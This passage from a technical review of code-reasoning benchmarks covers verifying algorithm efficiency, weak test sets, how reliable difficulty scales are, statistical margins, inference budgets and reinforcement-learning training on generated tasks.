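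The last check uses a verifier that combines three kinds of evidence. *AlgoBench* also applies this verifier to the models' programs, because a slow program can pass if the time limit is long.

The verifier first analyses the structure of the code. If a loop over all N items sits inside a loop over all Q queries, for example, the program probably takes about N × Q steps. It then looks for signs of particular algorithms, which it records as tags. A function that passes stored updates down a tree before searching further gets the tag for a lazy segment tree. Each task lists expected and forbidden tags.

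Finally, the verifier times the program on inputs of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 32,000 items, using the median of five runs at each size. It fits the times to

T(n) = c · n^α · (log n)^γ,

where c depends on the speed of the machine and α is the growth exponent. A program is too slow if its fitted α exceeds the target by more than 0.15.

This easily separates a program that takes n² steps from one that takes n. As the input grows from 1,000 to 32,000 items, the first takes 1,024 times as long and the second 32 times. A program that takes n log n steps takes 48 times as long, which is much closer to 32. Over this range, n log n stays within little more than 1% of a constant times n^1.12, and running times often vary by more than that between runs. The fit therefore can't reliably separate the growth due to α from the growth due to the logarithm. If the target is α = 1, a fitted exponent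 of 1.12 is also within the tolerance.

The small inputs make timing even less precise. At 100 million steps a second, a program that takes n log n steps needs about 5 milliseconds for 32,000 items, so its start-up time can distort the result. Larger inputs would reduce this distortion but do little to make the logarithmic factor easier to detect, since it grows by only about 5% when the input doubles from one million to two million items.

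On 280 programs with known labels, timing alone gave the right label 74.5% of the time, code structure alone 86.9%, and code structure with tags 89.2%. Adding timing to structure and tags raised accuracy to 91.8%, a gain of 2.6 points, or about seven programs.

The tags are a problem for a test of algorithmic reasoning because a model may invent an equally fast method that lacks the expected structure. The verifier then gives the solution no credit for optimal running time. The solution still counts as correct if it passes the functional tests, so this affects only *AlgoBench*'s measures of efficiency.

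### GT003 and wrong programs that pass

One *AlgoBench* task, GT003, is to write a program that solves the 0-1 knapsack problem. Each item has a weight and a value, and the program must choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. A greedy program keeps taking the item with the most value per unit of weight that still fits. This can fail because items can't be split. Suppose the limit is 10, one item has weight 6 and value 9, and two others each have weight 5 and value 7. The greedy program takes the first item, has no room for another and returns 9, although the other two items fit together and are worth 14.

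A correct solution to GT003 uses dynamic programming. The models wrote greedy programs instead, but these passed every functional test in the sampled runs, so pass@1 was 100%. The verifier gave none of the programs credit for using the required algorithm.

This mainly shows that the tests are too weak, though *AlgoBench* presents it as a reason to check algorithms as well as outputs. The greedy programs give wrong answers, and a single test like the one above would have caught the error. The paper mentions trap cases on which the greedy rule is invalid, but the functional tests used to grade the models evidently left them out. GT003 may be one of the roughly 19 tasks on which the old solution still passes.

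The mistake matters because GT003 is one of the 11 problems on which *AlgoBench* fully verified its older models, so it is worth 9.1 percentage points. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap between the share of problems solved within five attempts and the share solved with an efficient algorithm is exactly 9.1 points, so GT003 alone could account for it.

A generator can easily make sure that the hidden tests catch each incorrect algorithm a task is meant to defeat. It can run the algorithm and a brute-force solution on random small inputs until their outputs differ, then add that input to the hidden tests. If the outputs never differ, the algorithm probably solves the task, and the task should be rejected.

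### HardTestGen and the older test sets

Slow programs are harder to catch, because they run quickly on small inputs and often on large random ones too. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, gives the example of a contest problem about a row of squares of different heights. A player may keep stepping right as long as the next square is no higher, and the program must find the largest possible number of moves. One program starts at each square in turn and counts the steps. This is fast when the heights are random, because most walks end after a step or two, but 100,000 squares in descending order take about 5 billion steps, which exceeds the time limit.

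*HardTestGen* asks a language model to describe plausible faulty programs and then write code that generates inputs on which they fail. The model also writes some small inputs directly, and code that generates random inputs. If a problem has yes-or-no answers, the model writes separate generating code for each answer, since otherwise nearly every random input might have the answer "no". To get the expected outputs, the method runs up to eight human-written solutions and requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

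*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) argues that older test sets are unreliable because 60% of programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong, and 46% of those that pass in CodeContests are correct but too slow. Both numbers appear to come from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), where the 46% includes 4% that were wrong, so only 42% were correct but too slow. The AlphaCode researchers took 50 problems from each set that a small model had solved and checked one passing program per problem by hand. The model had up to a million attempts per problem on CodeContests and 10,000 on APPS, which gave many wrong programs a chance to pass. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model's first answer passes when it should not.

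He et al.'s own measurements are more useful. He et al. compared test results with official tests or verdicts from the contest sites. The table gives precision, the percentage of passing programs that are correct. TACO is another older problem collection.

| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest problems | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0 | 17.8 | 87.8 | 63.3 |
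| CodeContests | 51.6 | 10.8 | 84.7 | 57.7 |
| HardTestGen | 79.2 | 55.9 | 93.2 | 82.4 |

Precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, depends on the model as well as the tests. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 20% of wrong ones. If a model writes correct programs 60% of the time, 88% of its passing programs are correct. If it writes them only 10% of the time, 36% are. Weak tests therefore distort scores most for weak models and hard problems.

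The new tests also reject fewer correct programs than the older sets. For programs written by people, though, TACO's precision was slightly higher, at 81.5% compared with 79.1% for the new tests. *Codehacks* (2025) notes that contest sites' own tests sometimes miss faulty programs, so the official verdicts aren't perfect either.

*HardTestGen* needs human-written solutions, so it can't check a newly invented task. A task generator can use *HardTestGen*'s method for finding difficult inputs, but it still has to get the expected outputs from brute force and a vote.

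### Generators with and without a language model

The AlphaCode researchers made additional tests without a language model by slightly changing existing inputs, for example by increasing a number or swapping two letters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. Adding these tests and removing problems that had too few tests cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. But many slow programs still passed, probably because a small change to an ordinary input rarely produces the worst case. A language model can instead read the problem and design an input that exposes a particular mistake.

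Programmatic generation often makes it easier to ensure that a task's answer is correct. A template or a generator of random programs can compute the answer from how it built the task, and CodeWalk runs its merged solutions through the same check that grades the models. Mistakes still happen, but they come from one program that a person can inspect and fix. A single bug in that program can affect a whole task family, as may have happened in BeyondBench's medium suite.

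A language model can invent more varied problems, but each one can contain a different mistake, so each needs its own check. The model that writes the problems might also find them easier than other models do. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-R1 write 104 problems to compare with those from o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.0 points higher on its own problems than on o4-mini's, but GPT-5 also scored 4.8 points higher on them, so most of the difference probably arose because DeepSeek-R1's problems were easier. This suggests that a model gains little in the ranking from writing the problems, but the test would not reveal errors that all of the models share.

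## Setting the difficulty scale and reading the scores

A suite can pass every validity check and still have a poor difficulty scale. For example, adding pairs of travellers did not reliably make River Crossing harder, and longer words made some letter puzzles easier. A difficulty parameter is meaningful if raising it makes tasks harder, even for models not used to set the scale, and changes little else about them.

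Some testers define difficulty structurally, by properties of the task such as program length, amount of branching or required running time. Others define it empirically, by the rate at which models fail. A structural scale stays the same from year to year, but models may not fail more often at its higher levels. An empirical scale avoids this problem, but it depends on which models the tester ran and doesn't show why they failed.

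### How well structure predicts failure

*A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning* (Liu and Jabbarvand, 2025) tested whether cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, predicts failure. Liu and Jabbarvand used their tool, ExeRScope, to analyse how well six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, predicted the outputs of 1,450 Python programs. The tool uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. For every model, success had a moderate to strong negative correlation with both complexity and the number of loop iterations.

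However, success did not fall steadily as complexity rose. A correlation can be strongly negative even when accuracy rises between some levels. If accuracy at four successive levels is 90%, 70%, 75% and 50%, the rank correlation is −0.8, even though accuracy rises from the second level to the third. A tester who needs the levels ordered by difficulty has to check the score for each one.

Later models also do worse on complex code. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) sorted programs by nine structural measures, including nesting and calls to outside libraries, and kept only those that were clearly low or clearly high on at least six. Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning effort predicted 78.4% of outputs correctly in the low group and 44.4% in the high group.

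These groups differ in more than structure because the high group comes entirely from real software projects, where a value is often an object with many fields. When the models had to infer an input from an output, their average score fell by 37 points if every field had to be right, but by only 17 with partial credit. Much of the drop on that task therefore probably comes from having to get more values right at once.

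*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) found the opposite pattern for four reasoning models, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The programs they failed on had an average cyclomatic complexity of 2.78, compared with 4.10 for those they got right. The most common errors were in calculations, such as converting a very large number to binary, which a program can do without any branches. The models also failed about twice as often when the same programs were given unusual inputs rather than ordinary ones, a difference that a measure of the program alone can't predict.

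A program's structure is an even less reliable guide to whether models can write it. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 865 tasks from four benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the most predictive single measure of the reference solution explained 32% of the variation in failure rates. On HumanEval and MBPP, the measures explained almost none of it. This is weak evidence against the measures, because most of those tasks have short solutions and were solved by every model.

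All six models failed on 114 tasks, of which 76 came from BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of tasks that use many software libraries. Sharifloo and colleagues inspected the failures and found that models often mistook a task for a more familiar one or left out a step of the algorithm. They also found many tasks with vague descriptions but strict tests. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4 followed a networking convention and skipped two special addresses, while Llama 3.3 70B followed the prompt literally and passed. Llama failed 101 of the 148 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks and Claude failed 109, although Llama was much weaker on the other benchmarks.

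Each model had only one attempt, so some of the 114 tasks may not be very hard. If each of six models has an independent 20% chance of solving a task, all six will fail 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

### Selecting tasks because models fail them

Luck has a larger effect when a tester uses failures to decide which tasks to keep. Suppose a generator produces 1,600 tasks and a model has a 50% chance of solving each one. The tester gives the model four attempts per task and keeps the tasks it solves at most once. Four attempts can turn out in 16 equally likely ways. One has no successes and four have exactly one, so the tester keeps 5 in 16 tasks on average, or about 500.

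The model failed all four attempts on about 100 of these tasks and succeeded once on the other 400. Its score on them is therefore 20%, or 400 successes in 2,000 attempts. The selected tasks look much harder than the original pool, but the model will score about 50% again on new attempts.

A real pool also contains tasks that are hard for the model. If the tester adds 400 tasks with a true success rate of 10%, about 379 of them pass the same filter. The model then scores 15% on the selected tasks in the original attempts and 33% in fresh ones. More attempts per task make the filter more reliable. With 16 attempts and the same 25% cut-off, fewer than 4% of the tasks with a true success rate of 50% would pass.

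This is a form of the winner's curse, which researchers first described in auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the lease's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies the same effect on leaderboards, where the top model probably owes part of its score to luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 11 open models and found that choosing the best-scoring settings and then reporting that score consistently overstated performance.

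*BenchEvolver* gives each target model four attempts at a new problem and accepts the problem only if the models do worse on it than on the original. It starts from originals that the same models already solved reliably. Luck probably explains some of those successes and some of the failures on the new problems, so both choices exaggerate the drop in the target models' scores.

The targets for the hard problems were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose scores fell by an average of 42.4 points from the originals to the harder versions. The six other models, whose luck played no part in the selection, fell by an average of 40.9 points. Selection by luck therefore seems to explain little of the drop, although models from the same company may share weaknesses. Ratings from contest programmers who did not know which problems were new also support this conclusion. Their median difficulty rating, on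 the scale of the contest site Codeforces, was 1125 for the originals and 2100 for the new problems.

For the final benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, a second filter kept only problems that eight models together solved in 5 to 75% of attempts. Their average score therefore could not exceed 75%. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure what share of newly generated problems a model could solve. The 5% minimum also removes problems that may be valid but that the models almost never solved.

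*UniCode* chose original problems that models solved well, and the designers of Manufactoria set its difficulty tiers by the scores of four models, so both depend on how particular models performed. Fang and colleagues' CodeWalk avoids this dependence because its generator doesn't use model scores. *AlgoBench* requires the old solution to fail, which is also safer than relying on model scores because the old solution gives the same output every time.

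### How many tasks a level needs

Even without selection, a score based on a small number of tasks is imprecise. If a model solves 60% of 80 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 80) = 0.107,

or about 11 points either side. This formula assumes that the tasks are independent samples from the same task family.

The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. A model that solves none of 100 tasks would get a margin of zero, as if the tester knew that it could never solve one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends alternatives for small tests, including the Wilson interval, and a later comparison in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found it among the best for pass-or-fail data. For an observed success rate p on n tasks, its ends are

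[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For no successes in 100 tasks, the upper end is 3.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero on proofs with ten functions is therefore compatible with a small chance of success.

CodeWalk's complexity analysis has 80 tasks at each level. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with their Wilson intervals, in percent.

| Composition depth | Score | 95% interval |
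|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 68.8 | 58–78 |
| N = 2 | 65.0 | 54–75 |
| N = 3 | 57.5 | 47–68 |
| N = 10 | 35.0 | 25–46 |

The drop in score at ten functions is clear, but the order of the first three levels is uncertain. The difference between N = 2 and N = 3 is 7.5 points, plus or minus 15. The tester would need about 320 tasks per level to detect a difference of that size. Fang and colleagues also could not distinguish N = 2 from N = 3 on clone equivalence at any test size they tried.

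Running each task several times reduces the noise from random sampling of answers, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. Changing one feature of the same task and comparing the two results is often better, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out. Chen and colleagues did this with matched runs of short and long inputs.

### Floors, ceilings and guessing

A model that scores 100% could have just enough ability for the tasks or far more, and two models that score zero may differ greatly in ability. A useful scale therefore needs several difficulty levels that produce scores between these extremes. A drop from a perfect score may also understate the real decline.

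Guessing raises the minimum expected score. If a model solves a fraction k of tasks and guesses the rest with success rate g, its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g)/(1 − g). In clone equivalence, half the pairs are equivalent, so g is 50%. Correcting for guessing changes GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 98.8% to 72.3% into a drop from 97.6% to 44.6%, which is twice as large.

When the two answers are equally common, this corrected score equals the sum of the accuracies on the two kinds of pair, minus 100%. For GPT-5.6 Sol at N = 10, 45.8 + 98.8 − 100 again gives 44.6%. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, so the correction still makes sense when a model favours one answer instead of guessing at random.

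In complexity analysis, random guessing among the seven labels succeeds 14% of the time, but always choosing the most common label may do better. The generator rejects any chain that has the same label as its slowest function. Under this rule, 83.4% of candidate pairs passed but only 3.6% of ten-function chains did, so the remaining long chains may have an unusual mix of labels. The tester should therefore calculate, for each level, the score from always choosing that level's most common label.

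### Budgets, attempts and tools

A fixed token limit affects the highest levels first. CodeWalk limits complexity analysis to 4,096 tokens at every depth. A model that needs 1,000 tokens for each function can analyse four functions within that limit but not ten, even if it makes no mistakes.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits matter in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, much larger budgets than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. The table shows the gains, in percentage points averaged over the models, on four of the benchmarks: research-level mathematics, expert questions, command-line tasks and software repair. The last column covers runs in which the model never learned whether an answer was right.

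| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Study's budget, tokens | Gain from larger budget | Gain after first submission | Runs that exhausted the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 5.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 1.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 34.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 7.9% |

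The gains from more tokens and from more submissions overlap, because each further submission uses tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, allowing more submissions helped, but raising the token budget above its usual level hardly did. Most runs there ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer, so the token limit rarely stopped them. The FrontierMath figures are less certain because they come from only 12 problems.

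Feedback on whether an answer was right had its greatest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The study counted a run as solved if any submission was correct, even without feedback. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, so these figures partly measure whether a model ever found the answer rather than whether it would have chosen that answer.

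Small token budgets can also hide progress. On FrontierMath, most of the newer models kept improving with more tokens after the two oldest had stopped. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. For a generated suite, this means plotting the score against difficulty at two or more budgets. If the score drops at a higher difficulty level when the budget is larger, the smaller budget caused at least part of the original drop.

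The number of attempts also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose a model solves 90%, 50% and 10% of tasks at three increasingly difficult levels on the first attempt, and every task within a level is equally hard. If one success in five independent attempts is enough, the same model scores almost 100%, 97% and 41%, so the drop seems to begin at a harder level.

Tools can eliminate the drop, as they did for GPT-5.4 on the Whitespace problems. A score therefore applies to a model under particular conditions, and scores from two suites are comparable only if those conditions match.

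### Finding the cause of a falling curve

Five causes can produce much the same curve, but each responds to a different control.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall lost | Make the same change to published and unpublished problems of similar difficulty | The score falls more on the published problems |
| Steps accumulated | Have a computer carry out the steps, or supply correct intermediate results | The score recovers without any help with the method |
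| Budget exhausted | Raise the token, time and turn limits, and record why each run ended | The drop moves to a higher level or disappears |
| Specification unclear | Have several people solve the task from the statement alone, then clarify it and retest | The solvers disagree about the output, and the score recovers after the clarification |
| Algorithm not found | Supply an outline of the algorithm but no code, with the same limits | The score recovers with the outline but not with a larger budget |

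The budget and the specification are usually the easiest to check, and a problem with either can look like a failure of reasoning. The independence baseline p^N, which is the chance of getting all N steps right if each succeeds independently with probability p, gives a first estimate of how much of a drop in score accumulated errors could explain.

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* includes a direct test of accumulated errors. The researchers took 439 failures caused by a wrong calculation, gave each model the correct part of its reasoning along with the right result, and had it continue. This fixed almost 60% of the failures. In the remaining 181, the model often misused the correct value or made another mistake.

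The experiment has no control group in which the models retried failed cases without help. As with selected tasks, some failures are bad luck and disappear on a second attempt. If the models would have solved 20% of these cases on a plain retry, the correct calculations account for only about 40 of the 60 points. Any test for one of the five causes needs such a group if it starts from failures.

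## Training models on the generator's own tasks

Anyone with a generator's code can also use it to make training data. The generator bases its random choices on a starting number, the seed, so a tester can pick a new seed to get tasks that no model has been trained on. But a developer can run the same program with other seeds and train a model on thousands of similar tasks. After enough Manufactoria puzzles about finding a colour pattern, for instance, the model may be able to build the table of nodes for any pattern. It can then solve a new puzzle by reusing that method and filling in the colours, without having become better at finding methods.

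### Learning from passes and failures

Developers often train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each task, a grader gives each answer a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers with higher rewards more likely. In GRPO, a common version of the method, the adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the others in its group. The advantage of an answer is

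A = (r − m) / s,

where r is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose 2 of 16 programs pass and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Then m = 0.125 and s = 0.33, so each passing program has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failing one about −0.4.

If all 16 programs fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the rewards then give the model nothing to learn from. The hardest tasks are therefore the least useful for training, at least until the model solves one by luck.

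### From no successes to nearly 100%

Sun and colleagues tried to get around this with their DELTA tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on HAS, the Manufactoria family in which a factory must accept tapes that contain a given colour pattern. They used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts.

At first, only programs that passed every test earned a reward, and the model did not improve. Rewarding the share of tests passed then gave the model something to learn from, but the reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passing every test. Partial credit can reward poor programs. For example, a factory that accepts every tape passes every test where accepting is correct.

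Training worked when the reward gave partial credit at first and later counted only full passes. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed. The success rate then jumped and eventually reached nearly 100%.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term from 2022 for when a model memorizes a small training set and only much later does well on new examples. The resemblance is loose, because here the model also failed on the training tasks until the jump. The jump may also come from steady exponential growth rather than a sudden insight, since each success makes further successes more likely. If the success rate doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to 100%, but the first rise looks flat on a graph with a linear scale.

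The jump also occurred with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, and on other tasks. Reusing earlier successful answers made the jump happen earlier but slowed the improvement after it. Showing the model its failed tests also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable.

The partial-credit stage doesn't always work. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the share of tests passed rose a little, but the model never wrote a fully correct program.

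Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with easier puzzles. The model practised on three basic families and then on one of two families of similar difficulty. Practice on REGEX, where the factory checks whether a tape matches a pattern, prepared the model to master the HAS family almost completely, but practice on COMPR, where the factory reads colours as binary digits and compares numbers, did not. REGEX and HAS both involve recognizing patterns, so the benefit seems to depend on how similar the methods are.

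### What the model could do afterwards

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues trained the same model on BouncingSim, where it writes programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training set had 1,000 Basic-tier tasks from each of six families. The untrained model could already solve some of these, so it was enough to reward only full passes. After 300 training steps, they tested the model on harder scenes from the same families, scenes that combine two families, and scenes meant to require a different idea.

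| Test tasks | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same kinds, Basic tier | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, Easy tier | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, Medium tier | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, Hard tier | under 10% |
| Two kinds combined, Basic tier | 60–70% |
| Special periodic paths | near 0% |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the combined tasks or the tasks outside the Basic tier. Its success rate on the combined tasks after training is about what the independence baseline predicts. If it handles each kind 70 to 85% of the time, it should handle both 49 to 72% of the time. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model only has to merge two pieces of simulation code, which is easier than combining two ideas in a mathematical argument.

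The failure on periodic paths is harder to interpret. In these scenes, a ball bounces straight back and forth between two rotating polygons, one inside the other. Sun and colleagues choose the speed so that the ball always meets a side at the same angle. Two hexagons, for example, turn by a multiple of 60 degrees during each crossing. Recognizing this pattern allows a shortcut, but the laws of motion are unchanged, so a correct general simulator should also get these scenes right.

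The trained model's programs may therefore work only for typical scenes. Alternatively, small numerical errors may add up, since the test checks the ball's position at evenly spaced times over several bounces. The result is weak evidence that the model can't find new ideas, because the task doesn't strictly require a new idea.

### Sharpening old skills or adding new ones

Sun and colleagues present HAS as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) had argued the opposite in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the original version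 of a 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts.

The reversal is possible because varied attempts raise pass@k when k is large. Suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training raises that chance to 90% on six problems in ten and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 54% while pass@256 falls to 60%. On this view, training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but makes it lose some of its rarer solutions. Lucky guesses can't easily explain the untrained models' success on coding problems, because a program has to pass every test.

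HAS is a counterexample to the claim that a trained model solves only what its untrained version can solve in a reasonable number of attempts. But zero successes in 128 attempts at a puzzle don't show that the untrained model lacks the skill, because its success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Across all 100 test puzzles, there were no successes in 12,800 attempts, but the average rate could still be up to about 1 in 4,300. Sun and colleagues generated 768 programs per training step, so at that rate a correct one would appear about every six steps.

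A model can also be capable of getting each part of a solution right but almost never get them all right in the same program. Suppose a program depends on ten decisions, and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It would write a correct program about six times in a million, so 128 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 99%, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

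This seems close to what happened on HAS. On the BRRR puzzle, the untrained model had the right plan but could not write a working program. Training may have made it reliable at using the invented syntax and at backtracking after choosing a wrong colour. That is a new ability in practice, though it doesn't show that the model invented the underlying method.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that changing a small share of tokens can produce most of the gain from such training. They compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on 120 competition mathematics problems. Training raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed on the most likely next token. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5%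 of the gain. Just forcing the untrained model to begin its answers with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain.

Making the untrained model favour its most likely answers brought no gain on these problems, so that effect alone does not explain the improvement. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. Training had therefore made the model's answers somewhat less varied, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

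Training on a stronger model's worked solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that it raised a small model's success rate at every number of attempts. Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a few such solutions to problems near the limit of a model's ability. Across five models, this raised pass@256 on mathematics by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

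Experiments on composition also suggest that a model needs some initial success. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used chains of four string operations, similar to the toy generator's tasks. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Training first on composed examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part arithmetic problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts, but one that had practised only the separate skills did not improve.

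*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that the separate skills can be enough if the model has learned them well. The disagreement may be due to differences in how often models combine the skills correctly before training, because reinforcement learning can only reward combinations that occur.

### Training on CodeWalk tasks

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on joined tasks from CodeWalk using rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method. The model worked as an agent and attempted each task eight times. The researchers kept at most one successful attempt per task and trained the model to imitate it. They started with single problems, then added pairs and finally triples. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on held-out tasks.

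| Task | Training | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | None | 44.6 | 18.3 | 7.4 |
| | Single problems | 63.4 | 42.7 | 8.7 |
| | Singles and pairs | 65.0 | 46.3 | 11.5 |
| | Singles, pairs and triples | 66.9 | 52.4 | 12.5 |
| Clone equivalence | None | 76.6 | 68.0 | 38.9 |
| | Single problems | 93.1 | 86.9 | 53.8 |
| | Singles and pairs | 96.2 | 88.9 | 54.6 |
| | Singles, pairs and triples | 96.4 | 89.5 | 56.3 |

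Success on pairs of bugs rose by 34.1 points, but 24.4 of these came from training on single bugs. A model that fixes more single bugs should also fix more pairs. If the fully trained model's chance of fixing each bug were independent of the others, it would fix 45% of pairs and 30% of triples. It actually fixed 52.4% of pairs but only 12.5% of triples.

Fang and colleagues credit the joined tasks with the gains after the first round. However, each round continued from the previous round's model, so the final model also had more training than the earlier ones. A fairer comparison would train another model for the same number of rounds on single problems only. The repair results come from just 53 validation tasks, so the five-point gain on triples could be partly chance.

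If the held-out clone equivalence tasks are balanced like those in the main test, the untrained model's 38.9% on triples is below chance and the trained model's 56.3% is only slightly above it. Much of the gain may then come from the trained model giving an answer more often, rather than judging equivalence better.

### Training on altered contest problems

*BenchEvolver* tests whether training on generated tasks helps with problems from other sources. The model gpt-oss-20b made harder versions of LiveCodeBench problems that it had solved in all five attempts. The generator accepted a new problem only if the model did worse on it but still sometimes solved it, which made the accepted problems well suited to reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the same model on 880 original problems, on 586 new ones, or on both sets. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

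| Test | Before training | Original problems | New problems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later hard LiveCodeBench problems | 40.0 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy problems | 64.6 | 70.8 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| Problems altered by Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5 | 33.7 | 38.2 | 37.3 |

The researchers highlight that the gain on hard LiveCodeBench problems was 70.7% larger when they added the new problems than when they trained on the originals alone. The difference is 3.6 points, or about three of the test's 80 problems. They also reported each training set's best score from any point in training, and they chose that point using the test itself, so all the gains are probably somewhat too high. A small real benefit is still plausible because the new problems helped on all three tests.

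CodeWalk's largest gain was 34.1 points, on new examples of the tasks the model had practised. *BenchEvolver*'s largest gain was 8.7 points, but this is better evidence of improved general coding ability because two of *BenchEvolver*'s three tests consist of published contest problems. The models and training methods also differ, so we can't tell from these gains which generator makes better training data.

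### A study with fully known training data

With commercial models, nobody outside the company can measure how far a test task is from the training data. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond the Training Distribution* by training small models from scratch. They generated about 7 million formulas with one variable and up to six operations, such as addition, sine and square root. The model sees 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a formula that produces each output from its input.

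The researchers measured the distance between formulas in two ways, by comparing how the formulas are built and by comparing the shapes of their graphs. For each measure, they trained models on formulas from the central 80% and tested them on other formulas from the same region and on formulas from the outer 20%.

Formulas with unfamiliar graphs were no harder for the model, which solved 13.1% in both regions. With unfamiliar structures, its success rate fell from 18.8% to 13.0%. Larger models did better on both, but the gap for structure remained. The models were evidently better at producing new behaviour from familiar constructions than at producing new constructions.

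Results also depended on how the training formulas varied. A model trained on formulas with varied graphs solved 30.5% of similar test formulas but about 10% of those chosen in other ways. A model trained on formulas that varied in both graph and structure solved about 19% of the formulas in every test.

Voigt and colleagues conclude that what looks like algorithmic reasoning in large models is often interpolation between training examples. Their experiment is too narrow to support this, because the models had at most eight layers and could not write out reasoning before answering. The outer formulas may also be harder to find in general, which the researchers could have checked by training another model on that region. The study does show that new inputs and outputs alone are a weak test of whether a model can produce new kinds of programs.

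### What a test maker should hold back

Keeping the test seeds out of training is the minimum precaution, and it protects only against memorized tasks. The HAS test puzzles were new to the trained model, but its score still rose from zero to nearly 100% because the puzzles required the method it had practised. A high score on new seeds therefore can't show whether a model worked out a method during the test or learned it beforehand.

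Holding back a range of difficulty settings from training is more informative if the larger settings require something new from the program. A longer list often doesn't, but BouncingSim's harder tiers do to some extent, and the trained model's score fell steeply on them. Combinations of familiar parts that don't appear in training are also worth testing, although the BouncingSim results show that a model may learn to merge parts it has practised separately.

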